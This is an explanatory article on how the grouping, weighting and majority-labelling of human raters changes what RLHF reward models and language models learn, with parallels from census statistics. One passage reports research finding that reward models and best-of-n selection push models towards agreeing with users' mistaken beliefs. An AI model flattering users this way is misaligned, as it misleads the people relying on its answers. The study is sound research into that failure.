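# How the grouping of human raters changes what language models are trained to prefer

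## How human ratings become a training target, and where groups enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A developer pays raters, also called annotators, to compare answers, then adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind they preferred. Raters differ by country, age, politics and much else. Developers and researchers often sort them into groups, for instance to recruit a balanced pool or to check whose views a finished model resembles. They have to choose where to draw the lines between groups. For example, raters from Spain and Portugal can form two groups or one. Whether this choice changes which answers training favours depends on what the developer does with the groups.

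A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the rest of training into three stages. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then fits a second model, the reward model, to human comparisons of answers so that it can score them, and finally trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Companies usually repeat these stages, since they keep collecting comparisons and updating the reward model.

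Human comparisons are one of several influences on how current systems are trained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", while its later training as a whole aims at the values in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning and adds that feedback from users' thumbs buttons may also be used in training. The summary does not separate human preferences from those generated by other AI models. Findings about human raters are therefore relevant to today's products, but nobody outside the company can tell how much human ratings affect them.

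### From two answers to a score

A rater typically sees a prompt (the question or instruction given to the model) and two answers side by side. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants used a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", to mark which answer they would rather receive. Developers ask for comparisons partly because people score single answers inconsistently. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers fit a reward model to the comparisons because asking a person about every new answer would cost too much.

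The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let d be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. Then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

When two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the higher-scored answer is 73% when the scores differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

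To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is now the score of the answer the rater chose minus the score of the other one. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer is ahead by 1 and 1.31 if it is behind by 1. If 73 of 100 raters choose A over B and the two scores can move freely, the total penalty is lowest when A's score is log(73/27), or almost exactly 1, above B's. With more than two answers, the ideal fit ranks each answer by its Borda score, the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The resulting scores are the preference target, the ranking or score over possible answers that training pushes the language model towards.

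The 73 votes can arise in different ways. All 100 raters may lean slightly towards A, with 27 choosing B by mistake, or 73 may firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. The fitted gap is the same in both cases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard methods follow the first interpretation, treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared judgement. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the preferences of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices at once.

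Some of the disagreement in rating data is noise. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons three days later, they chose the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The sample is small and the task specialised, but the result suggests that a fair part of the disagreement could come from individual raters being inconsistent. Such inconsistency gives no reason to expect one group to differ from another, whereas stable differences in preference might well follow group lines.

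A comparison that records only which answer a person prefers also leaves out how much they care, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists as the main weakness of the format. Economists and computer scientists measure the possible damage by a rule's distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average benefit and the average benefit of what the rule selects. For example, 50 of 100 people might prefer A but get a benefit of about 0.5 from either answer, while the other 50 get 1 from B and 0 from A. A rule that selects A would then yield a total benefit of about 25, where B would have yielded about 75, a ratio of about 3.

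The example comes from *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), who credit the measure to Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein. The votes are tied at 50 to 50, so they give no reason to reject A. Gölz and colleagues applied the measure to language models and proved that some distortion is unavoidable when each person supplies a single comparison, however many people take part.

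### From the score to the language model

In the last stage the developer trains the language model to raise the expected score of its answers, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before. The penalty is there to keep the model close to what it has already learned. In the idealised case the outcome has a simple form, which Halpern and colleagues set out:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

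The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the developer sets β, the strength of the optimisation. Because the score is in an exponent, a modest difference in scores can shift a lot of probability from one answer to another. The table applies the formula to a prompt with two possible answers that the model originally gave equally often.

| Raters who prefer A | Score gap | Model gives A, β = 1 | Model gives A, β = 5 | Model gives A, β = 10 |
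|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 73% | 0.99 | 73% | 99% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the model's answers split the same way the raters do. At β = 10, a 55–45 split among raters leads the model to give the majority's answer nearly nine times in ten, even though a handful of different raters could have reversed that split. Real training only approximates the formula, so these figures show the direction and rough scale of the effect and are not predictions about any product.

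Experimental evidence supports the mechanism. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied prompts in which the user states a mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

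The team then had a language model generate several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. On prompts where the scores favored agreement, generating more answers made the selected answer more likely to endorse the mistake, and on the other prompts less likely. This selection is sensitive to the order of the scores even when the gap is tiny. With two equally likely answers and eight draws, the lower-scored answer is selected only if all eight draws produce it, a chance of 1 in 256. So if treating the raters differently changes which of two answers scores slightly higher, the trained model can change far more than the scores did.

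Some developers skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons (*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, 2026). An answer's score is then implicit in how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was. In the idealised analysis by Gölz and colleagues, both methods lead to the same result, and the same questions about raters arise for both.

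### Four points at which groups enter

The Bradley-Terry penalty does not refer to a rater's country or age. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that such a training loss still acts as a rule for combining preferences, whether or not its designers think of it as one. Someone has to introduce groups into the process, and can do so when recruiting raters, weighting their ratings, summarizing the ratings within each group, or reporting results.

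Recruitment determines who rates. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers have mostly hired raters through online labour services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. It suggests choosing a subset of people that represents everyone the system will affect, which requires categories to balance. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports ratings collected in several countries. In India, 69% of the raters were men, compared with 54% in a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The project also recorded education and political orientation but did not balance on them. Doing so would probably have produced a different subset.

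Weighting leaves the pool as it is and changes how much each person counts. The standard method in survey research is to calculate a group's weight by dividing its share of the population by its share of the pool. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two types of annotator, each half of the population. In the pool, type A supplies two thirds of the annotations and type B one third. The weights are then 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75 for type A and 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5 for type B. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so the team rescaled them to 1 and 2 and entered every type B annotation twice.

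A developer can also reduce each group to a single result before combining the groups. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that cluster raters by demographics or by rating patterns and fit a separate reward model to each cluster. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) provides a more extreme example, although it models differing human preferences when a language model is in use, without changing its training. One variant in its experiments reduces each demographic group to one representative viewpoint, which removes any disagreement within the group, and then combines the groups with equal or unequal weights.

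Something similar often happens when the whole pool of raters is treated as one group. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems record only the majority's choice on each pair before fitting the reward model, so a 55–45 vote is treated the same as a 100–0 vote in training.

Raters can be grouped after training, when results are reported. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, took ten groups defined by age, gender and region and calculated what share of each group fell in the quarter of annotators closest to a model's own judgements. Different age brackets would have produced different shares for the same model. This grouping affects training only if a developer acts on the results, for example by recruiting more people from a group with a low share.

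### Changing the raters and redrawing the groups

A partition divides the raters into groups so that each rater belongs to exactly one. A partition effect is a change in the result when the same ratings by the same people are grouped differently. It is easy to confuse with a composition effect, which is a change in the result because different people rate or because people get different weights.

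If four of nine raters prefer answer A and five prefer answer B, B wins a plain count. Either of two composition effects could reverse that result. If the developer replaces two of B's supporters with two people who prefer A, A wins by six to three. If the developer instead keeps the original nine raters and gives each of A's four supporters a weight of 1.5, A wins by six to five.

Now keep the original nine people and their votes, sort them into three groups of three, and let the majority in each group decide that group's choice:

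| Partition | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Groups won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, A, B | A, A, B | B, B, B | A wins 2 to 1 |
| Second | A, A, A | A, B, B | B, B, B | B wins 2 to 1 |

Regrouping the raters changes the winner, even though the raters, their preferences and their weights stay the same. This partition effect depends on how preferences are summarized within each group.

An experiment by Eckman and colleagues found a composition effect, which is not evidence for a partition effect. They simulated two types of annotator on 3,000 tweets, with type B more inclined to find a tweet offensive, and trained classifiers on balanced and unbalanced pools. Classifiers trained on unbalanced pools estimated probabilities that were further from the population's actual share of "offensive" judgements, and the error grew as the difference between the two types increased. Doubling the type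 B annotations largely removed the problem. The classifiers' accuracy on the yes-or-no decision barely differed, and for hate speech, a much rarer label, the correction did not help on the full set of tweets.

That is reasonable evidence, though from simulated annotators, that it matters who rates and how much weight their ratings get. The team did not test what happens when every annotation and weight stays the same but the annotators are grouped differently.

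A single decision can cause both effects. New recruitment quotas bring in new raters, and new weighting categories usually change the weights of existing raters. An experiment meant to isolate a partition effect therefore has to change only the group boundaries, keeping the ratings and each person's weight fixed.

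## When redrawing the groups changes the result, and when it cannot

If a developer changes only how raters are grouped, some methods of combining the groups always produce the same preference target, while others can reverse it. Simple arithmetic is enough to tell these methods apart, and most of it requires only two answers and the share of raters who prefer one of them.

### Averages weighted by group size

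Give each of N raters a number, such as 1 for preferring answer A and 0 for preferring answer B. Sort the raters into groups, and let group g have n_g members. The average of the group means, weighted by size, then follows in three steps:

1. A group's mean is the sum of its members' numbers divided by n_g.
2. Weighting by size multiplies that mean by n_g / N. The n_g cancels, which leaves the sum of the members' numbers divided by N.
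3. Each rater belongs to exactly one group, so adding up the groups counts every number exactly once.

In symbols, where x_i is the number for rater i:

Σ (n_g / N) × (mean of group g) = (1 / N) × Σ x_i

The right-hand side does not depend on the groups, so the result is the same under every partition. If raters have individual weights, the same proof works with each group's total weight in place of its size.

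The earlier example, in which four of nine raters prefer A, illustrates this. One partition gave groups in which 2/3, 2/3 and none of the members prefer A, and the other gave groups in which all, 1/3 and none do. The group shares average 4/9 in both cases. The winner changed only because the example replaced each group's share with its majority choice.

The proof also needs weights in proportion to size. A developer might prefer to give every group the same weight, for instance to stop large countries from drowning out small ones. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, set out two conditions under which a plain average of ratios equals the ratio of the totals: all the denominators are equal, or all the ratios are. Applied to raters, equal weights give the pooled result if the groups are equally large or if the same share of each group prefers A. In general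 the difference is

pooled share − equal-weight mean = (covariance of group size and group share) / (mean group size)

If smaller groups lean towards A more than larger ones do, equal weights therefore raise A's result.

Giving groups equal weight also changes how much each person counts. If one group has 100 people and another has 200, each member of the smaller group gets twice the weight of each member of the larger one. Moving the boundary between groups can therefore change people's weights, which mixes a composition effect with the partition effect.

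### Why pooled training ranks answers by Borda score

Halpern and colleagues prove that the best fit to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda score. The proof assumes one prompt and a list of answers, where every pair is compared equally often and each answer can receive any score. Let p(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, and let σ(d) be the Bradley-Terry probability for a score gap of d.

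Now raise the score of y slightly. For each rater who chose y over z, the penalty falls at the rate 1 − σ(d). For each rater who chose z, it rises at the rate σ(d). On average the penalty changes at the rate

(1 − p) × σ(d) − p × (1 − σ(d)) = σ(d) − p

At the best fit, no small change to any score lowers the total penalty, so these terms must add up to zero over all of y's opponents:

Σ σ(score of y − score of z) = Σ p(y, z)

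Dividing the right-hand side by the number of opponents gives y's Borda score. The fitted model therefore predicts every answer's average success rate correctly, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

It follows that the model's scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. If y has a higher score than y′, the model gives y a better chance than y′ against every other answer, and a more than 50% chance of beating y′. So y has the higher predicted average and hence the higher Borda score. If the two scores are equal, so are the predicted averages and the Borda scores.

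Halpern and colleagues prove the result for any way of drawing the answers and trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) apply the result to RLHF.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red beats another colour in 7 of its 10 individual comparisons, blue in 6 and green in 2, so red has the highest Borda score even though three of the five people like blue best.

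Solving the equations above for this case puts red about 0.31 above blue and green about 1.24 below blue. The model then predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, although only 40% of the people prefer red to blue. It also predicts that red beats green 82% of the time, although everyone prefers red to green. The two errors cancel, so red's average is still the correct 70%.

Regrouping the raters can't change any of this. If all raters face the same comparisons, p(y, z) is the size-weighted average of the groups' shares, by the proof in the previous section. The pooled Borda score is then the size-weighted average of the groups' Borda scores:

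Borda(y) = Σ (n_g / N) × (Borda score of y in group g)

Averaging each group's Borda scores, weighted by group size, gives the same ranking as pooling all the raters, however a developer divides them into groups.

The training penalty depends only on how many raters chose each answer in each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues call a rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the choices but is never given to the reward model. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Sorting the customers by income and averaging the groups, weighted by size, would not change this outcome. To change it, the company would have to recruit different people, change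 their weights, or combine the groups in some other way.

Training software usually processes the data in small batches, which is another partition. This is also harmless when the penalty is a sum over comparisons. Yuan and colleagues show that other measures do not add up this way, including the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true labels. They prove that the Dice score averaged one example at a time rises and falls with plain accuracy, so training on that average optimises accuracy rather than the Dice score.

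A real reward model can't give every answer an arbitrary score, because the same parameters determine all the scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case with six answers and two camps of raters whose rankings are almost opposite. All the raters prefer one particular answer to another, but the best-fitting linear reward model gives the second answer the higher score, because the larger disagreements dominate the fit. So the match with Borda scores can fail, but regrouping the raters still doesn't change the result, because the penalty uses only the pooled counts.

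### Young's consistency axiom

Voting theorists have studied the related question of whether two groups of voters that reach the same decision separately will also reach it together. *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) surveys the answers. In 1975 the economist H. Peyton Young called a voting rule consistent if, whenever two separate groups have at least one winner in common under the rule, the winners when they vote together are exactly the candidates who won in both. In the simplest case, if each group chooses A, the combined electorate chooses A.

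Scoring rules meet this condition. Under a scoring rule, each voter ranks the candidates, each position earns a fixed number of points, and the highest total wins. Plurality voting gives one point for first place and none for the rest. The Borda count gives m − 1 points for first place among m candidates, m − 2 for second, and so on down to zero. Points add up across groups, so a candidate with the most points in each of two groups has the most points overall.

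Young proved that any consistent rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must be a scoring rule, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties. Merlin sets out the proof for rules that produce a full ranking. It represents each electorate as a point whose coordinates are the numbers of voters who hold each possible ranking. If A beats B in two electorates, consistency means that A also beats B in any mixture of them, so the electorates in which A beats B form a convex region, one without dents or holes. Those in which B beats A form its mirror image. A flat boundary can separate the two regions, and its equation is a weighted sum of how often A and B occupy each rank, with the points of a scoring rule as the weights.

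Among these rules, the Borda count is especially relevant to reward training. Merlin reports that a candidate's Borda total equals the number of voters who prefer it to each rival, summed over all rivals, and that no other set of points for the ranks has this property. A developer who collects only pairwise comparisons can therefore calculate Borda totals, but can't in general work out who would win under plurality voting.

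Consistency applies only when the groups agree. When the group winners differ, they don't determine the pooled winner. For example, if 99%, 20% and 20% of the raters in three equally large groups prefer A, the group winners are A, B and B, and B wins the pooled vote because only 46.3% of all raters prefer A. If the shares are instead 99%, 40% and 40%, the group winners are the same, but A wins the pooled vote with 59.7%. The groups' shares are enough to tell these cases apart, but that information is lost when only the winners are kept.

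Under a scoring rule, if every group in some partition has A as its only winner, A also wins when all the raters are pooled. So no other partition of the same raters can make every group choose B.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

When developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, every share p(y, z) becomes 1 or 0, so an answer's Borda score becomes the fraction of its opponents that it beats by majority vote. Ranking answers by the number of majority contests they win is the Copeland rule, and Halpern and colleagues show that this kind of preprocessing produces it. In the colour example, blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so training on majority labels would put blue first, while training on individual labels puts red first.

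Something similar happens when a developer asks only one person about each pair, because the data then show which option won but not by how much. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues proved that RLHF follows pairwise majorities in this case.

A case with nine raters and three answers shows that the Copeland rule isn't consistent. Group 1 has six raters. Two rank the answers A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Group 2 has three raters. Two rank the answers A, C, B, and one ranks them C, A, B.

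| | Group 1 | Group 2 | All nine raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4–2 | 3–0 | 7–2 |
| B against C | 4–2 | 0–3 | 4–5 |
| C against A | 4–2 | 1–2 | 5–4 |
| **Copeland winner** | three-way tie | A | C |
| Borda points for A, B, C | 6, 6, 6 | 5, 0, 4 | 11, 6, 10 |
| **Borda winner** | three-way tie | A | A |

A ties for first in Group 1 and wins Group 2 outright, yet C wins when all nine raters vote together. The majority labels in Group 2 don't show that A beat C by only one vote, while C beat B by three. Borda points keep those margins and can be added across groups. With five or more answers, the Copeland rule can pick a different overall winner even when both groups have the same outright winner.

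Ge and colleagues note that the Copeland rule also lacks the corresponding property for full rankings. They value the rule because, if the majority preferences on all pairs fit together into one ranking, it returns that ranking. The Borda count doesn't always do so, as the colour example shows.

The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century that every scoring rule sometimes passes over a candidate who would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Combined with Young's theorem, this means that no rule that treats all raters alike and all answers alike can be consistent and also choose such a candidate whenever one exists. The conflict applies to rules that name winners outright, but not to maximal lotteries, which give each answer a probability of being chosen.

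One compromise is the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counted over all raters and pairs. Disagreements add up across groups, so if the rule selects the same full ranking for two groups, it also selects that ranking for the two combined. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) develops a smooth approximation of the rule that developers could use as a training penalty.

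The lack of consistency matters only if the developer takes votes in separate groups. A single majority vote of the whole pool gives the same result however the raters are grouped. But a developer who sends the same comparison to several panels and keeps one majority label per panel has divided the raters into groups, even if the panels have no names.

### Three hundred raters, divided four ways

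In a larger example, three blocks of 100 raters compare answers A and B. In block 1, 99 raters prefer A, and 20 do in each of blocks 2 and 3. In total, 139 of the 300 raters (46.3%) prefer A, so B wins a plain count.

The developer can keep everyone in one pool, treat each block as a group, merge blocks 2 and 3, or merge blocks 1 and 2. To combine the groups, the developer can average their shares, weighted equally or by group size. Another option is to let each group cast all its votes for its majority choice, as in an election by districts, for which researchers have worked out worst-case bounds. The developer can also fit a separate reward model to each group and average the score gaps, weighted by group size. For a single pair, An and colleagues give the best-fitting gap as the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share preferring A. A positive gap favours A.

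| | One pool | 1, 2 and 3 separate | 1 separate, 2 and 3 merged | 1 and 2 merged, 3 separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share preferring A in each group | 46.3% | 99%, 20%, 20% | 99%, 20% | 59.5%, 20% |
| Mean share, weighted by size | 46.3%: B | 46.3%: B | 46.3%: B | 46.3%: B |
| Mean share, equal group weights | 46.3%: B | 46.3%: B | 59.5%: **A** | 39.8%: B |
| Group winners, weighted by size | B by 300–0 | B by 200–100 | B by 200–100 | **A** by 200–100 |
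| Mean score gap, weighted by size | −0.15: B | +0.61: **A** | +0.61: **A** | −0.21: B |

The size-weighted mean share selects B under every division. Each of the other methods selects A under at least one division, even though the raters' preferences stay the same.

Some of these switches are scale effects, because the number of groups changes. Under equal group weights, going from three groups to two by merging blocks 2 and 3 changes the winner from B to A. When the groups vote as blocs, merging blocks 1 and 2 does the same. With averaged score gaps, splitting the pool into three groups makes A win, and merging blocks 1 and 2 makes B win again.

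The last two columns isolate a zoning effect. Both have one group of 100 raters and one of 200, and they differ only in whether block 2 joins block 1 or block 3. That change reverses the winner under all three methods, but the direction depends on how the developer combines the groups. Putting block 2 with block 1 helps A if the groups vote as blocs and hurts A under the other two methods.

In the rows weighted by size, each person's weight stays the same when the groups are redrawn, so the switches there are pure partition effects. The equal-weight row also contains a composition effect. When blocks 2 and 3 form one group, each member of block 1 counts twice as much as anyone else, and that alone explains A's win.

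In the three rows weighted by size, the developer converts each group's share p into a number h(p) and then averages those numbers. Two equally large groups with shares p and q contribute the average of h(p) and h(q) before they are merged, and h at the midpoint of p and q afterwards. For the continuous curves and simple steps that developers would use, the two contributions are equal for all p and q only if the graph of h is a straight line. The graph is straight when h(p) is the share itself, so regrouping doesn't change that result. A majority vote is a step from 0 to 1 at 50%, and the log-odds curve gets very steep near 0% and 100%, so both of those results depend on how the raters are grouped. Worst-off-group rules also depend on the grouping, because they use the least satisfied group instead of an average.

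A wins with three separate groups because the log-odds curve is steep. Block 1 contributes a gap of +4.60, while blocks 2 and 3 contribute only −1.39 each. If five raters in block 1 switched to B, leaving 94 for A, the mean gap would drop just below zero and B would win. An and colleagues show that if block 1 were unanimous, no finite gap would fit best. The gap would keep growing until something else in the training limited it, and one unanimous group could outweigh all the others. A developer who averages separately trained reward models therefore gives nearly unanimous groups a lot of influence, perhaps without intending to.

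By the formula for the idealised trained model, with β = 5 and two answers that start out equally likely, the model gives answer A 95% of the time when the gap is +0.61 and 26% of the time when it is −0.21. The only difference between these two cases is which group block 2 belongs to.

Partitions of this kind can turn a minority into a majority because they follow large, real differences in preference among the raters. If the developer instead assigned the 300 raters at random to panels of three, an average of 44.5% of the panels would choose A, slightly below the 46.3% of individuals who do. Chance could still tip a close result, but random panels don't systematically turn a minority into a majority.

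### When groups judge different comparisons

In the examples so far, all raters judged the same comparisons. In practice, raters in different countries may see different prompts, and a new group may start work after the set of answers has changed. The pooled result can then be the opposite of the result within each group, which statisticians call Simpson's reversal.

In a hypothetical case, raters compare answers A and B only with a third answer, Z. Each group makes 100 comparisons, but Group 1 mostly sees B and Group 2 mostly sees A.

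| | A preferred to Z | B preferred to Z |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Group 2 | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Both groups | 42 of 100 (42%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

A's win rate against Z is ten percentage points higher than B's in each group, but B's is 26 points higher when the groups are pooled. A reward model fitted to all 200 comparisons would score A 0.32 below Z and B 0.75 above it, and a language model trained on those scores would learn to prefer B. Separate reward models for the two groups would both rank A above B.

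The result reverses because Group 2, which likes Z much more than Group 1 does, supplied 80% of A's comparisons but only 20% of B's. The invariance proof still holds for each answer separately, since 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% gives A's 42%. But the pooled figures for A and B weight the groups differently. If each group had supplied half of each answer's comparisons, A would have had 60% and B 50%.

Regrouping these raters doesn't change the result of pooled training, but it can change the within-group result. If the developer split the 200 comparisons at random into two halves, each half would probably show B ahead, as the pool does. The reversal appears only when the grouping separates raters by both taste and exposure. In this example, the within-group comparison is the better guide to what people prefer, because A's low pooled share mostly reflects who saw it. A developer can avoid the problem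 by assigning comparisons to raters at random, or partly correct it by weighting the comparisons so that each group counts equally for each answer.

Changing the list of answers can have a similar effect. In the colour example, people choose blue over red by three votes to two when green is not on the list. When green is added, red has the highest Borda score. Two groups with identical tastes could therefore produce different rankings if they saw different lists of answers.

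Even when groups rate different prompts, what a reward model learns about length or tone from one group's prompts affects its scores on another's, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public Anthropic dataset that combines two sets of comparisons. Raters were told to prefer helpful and honest answers in one set, and answers that didn't comply with harmful requests in the other. The researchers trained reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. These models gave wider ranges where the two aims conflicted, although the training data didn't indicate which instructions a rater had followed.

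## Scale effects, zoning effects and the ecological fallacy in population statistics

Census offices sort people into areas much as developers sort raters into groups. They publish most figures as totals or averages for tracts, counties or states, so anyone who uses the figures also accepts the boundaries. In 1934 C. E. Gehlke and K. Biehl showed that the size of the areas can affect the results. According to *S-maup* (Duque, Laniado and Polo, 2018), they started with 252 census tracts in Cleveland and merged them in steps until 25 areas were left. At each step they measured the correlation between income and juvenile delinquency among boys. A correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

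In *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* (1998), Reynolds quotes two series of correlations from other researchers. One strengthened steadily from −0.502 to −0.763 as the areas got larger. The other weakened at first from −0.563 but ended stronger, at −0.621.

The geographers Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor studied the effect systematically in 1979 and named it the modifiable areal unit problem. Wong explains in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (2004) that areas are "modifiable" because most boundaries are artificial and officials can redraw them. The problem has two parts: the scale effect, which comes from changing the number of areas, and the zoning effect, which comes from moving their boundaries.

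Wong gives an example from the 2000 census of Washington, D.C. The city had 188 tracts, divided into 433 block groups. The correlation between the number of white residents and the number of elderly residents was 0.32 across the tracts and 0.28 across the block groups. Each block group lies inside one tract, so the difference is a scale effect.

The mean share of non-white residents also differed, at 72% across the tracts and 56% across the city's 27 ZIP code areas. The true share for the whole city was 69%. These means give every area equal weight, and the ZIP code mean was lower than the true share because non-white residents made up a larger share of the more populous ZIP code areas.

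Duque and colleagues found almost no effect on the mean in their simulations, but they merged areas at random, so a region's size was unrelated to its values. The Washington figures show that real areas can differ from these simulations.

### Ninety-nine counties in Iowa

Openshaw and Taylor's best-known experiment used the 99 counties of Iowa. They found a correlation of 0.3466 across the counties between the Republican share of the 1968 presidential vote and the share of residents aged over 65 (over 60 in some accounts). They then merged the counties into fewer, larger districts in thousands of different ways and recalculated the correlation each time from the same county figures.

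Some of these divisions were zoning systems, in which the counties in a district have to be connected, as on an ordinary electoral map. Others were grouping systems, in which a district can combine counties from anywhere in the state. Every zoning system is also a grouping system, so dropping the requirement that counties be connected can only widen the range of possible results.

A 2026 reconstruction of the experiment, based on the share of residents aged over 60, found a county-level correlation of 0.22. It then drew 1,000 random divisions of each kind for each number of districts:

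| Number of districts | Correlations with connected zones | Correlations with free groupings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.363 to 0.990 | −0.594 to 0.985 |
| 12 | −0.184 to 0.842 | −0.110 to 0.925 |
| 24 | −0.015 to 0.732 | 0.032 to 0.842 |
| 48 | 0.044 to 0.501 | 0.068 to 0.601 |

An analyst free to choose the map of six districts could report either that Republicans did worse where more residents were old, or that the Republican share of the vote rose almost perfectly with the share of old residents. None of the random maps with 48 districts gave a negative correlation.

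The average correlation also rose in the reconstruction, to 0.59 for six zones and 0.67 for six free groupings. Part of that rise probably comes from weighting, because the reconstruction added up votes and residents, so populous counties dominated their districts. Openshaw and Taylor gave each county's percentage equal weight, and their correlations clustered near the original value, according to Reynolds.

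Reynolds also generated artificial data on the Iowa map with the same starting correlation of 0.3466. In one of the more extreme cases, random divisions into 45 regions gave correlations between 0.15 and 0.49, and divisions into ten regions gave correlations between −0.76 and 0.90. The average fell to 0.22 in that case but rose in others. Using fewer regions therefore makes the correlation less stable, but doesn't always make it stronger.

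### Why averages often correlate more strongly than individuals

The variation in any quantity consists of differences between group averages and differences among people within each group. Replacing each person's value with their group's average removes the within-group differences. Covariation, the extent to which two quantities rise and fall together, splits in the same way.

*Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of an epidemiological study that relied on county data, contains an invented example with 16 people in four groups of four. Each person has a value for x and a value for y. In the table, variation is the sum of squared distances from the average, and covariation is the sum of the products of each person's x and y distances. The correlation is the covariation divided by the square root of the product of the two variations.

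| | All 16 people | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in x | 31 | 20 | 11 |
| Variation in y | 56 | 14.5 | 41.5 |
| Covariation | −3 | 17 | −20 |
| Correlation | −0.07 | 0.998 | −0.94 |

Groups with a higher average x also have a higher average y, but within every group, people with higher x tend to have lower y. Across all 16 people, the two patterns nearly cancel. Averaging within each group removes the last column of the table and leaves an almost perfect correlation between the group averages, which does not hold among the members of any group.

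Correlations can grow even without opposite patterns, because averaging also removes noise. Suppose that a fifth of the variation in both x and y comes from one influence that everyone in a group shares, such as a local school system. The rest is individual chance, unrelated between x and y. The correlation across individuals is then 0.2. Averaging n people keeps the shared part intact and divides the variation due to chance by n:

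correlation between group averages = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/n)

The correlation between group averages is 0.71 for groups of 10 and 0.96 for groups of 100. It rises this way only if the members of each group share the influence. If someone assigned people to groups at random, averaging would shrink the effect of the schools as fast as it shrinks chance variation, and the correlation would stay around 0.2 on average.

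Merging neighbouring areas often works like the first case, because neighbours tend to be alike. But Reynolds points out that a correlation weakens if merging reduces the covariation by a larger proportion than the spread of the two quantities. In the Iowa data, divisions that lost similar amounts of variation still produced very different correlations, depending on which counties were grouped together.

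### Robinson and the ecological fallacy

In 1950 many sociologists used figures for areas to study how individuals vote, commit crimes or have children, because they had no data on the individuals. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* tested this practice on the 1930 US census, which recorded the race, birthplace and literacy of about 97 million people aged ten and over. An "ecological" correlation is a correlation between group averages or percentages.

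| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | 9 census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate, so race and illiteracy were only weakly linked for individuals. But the correlation across the nine divisions would have suggested that race almost determined literacy.

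For people born abroad, even the direction of the state-level relationship was wrong. About 10% of them were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. This is probably because immigrants settled mostly in states where the rest of the population was more literate than average.

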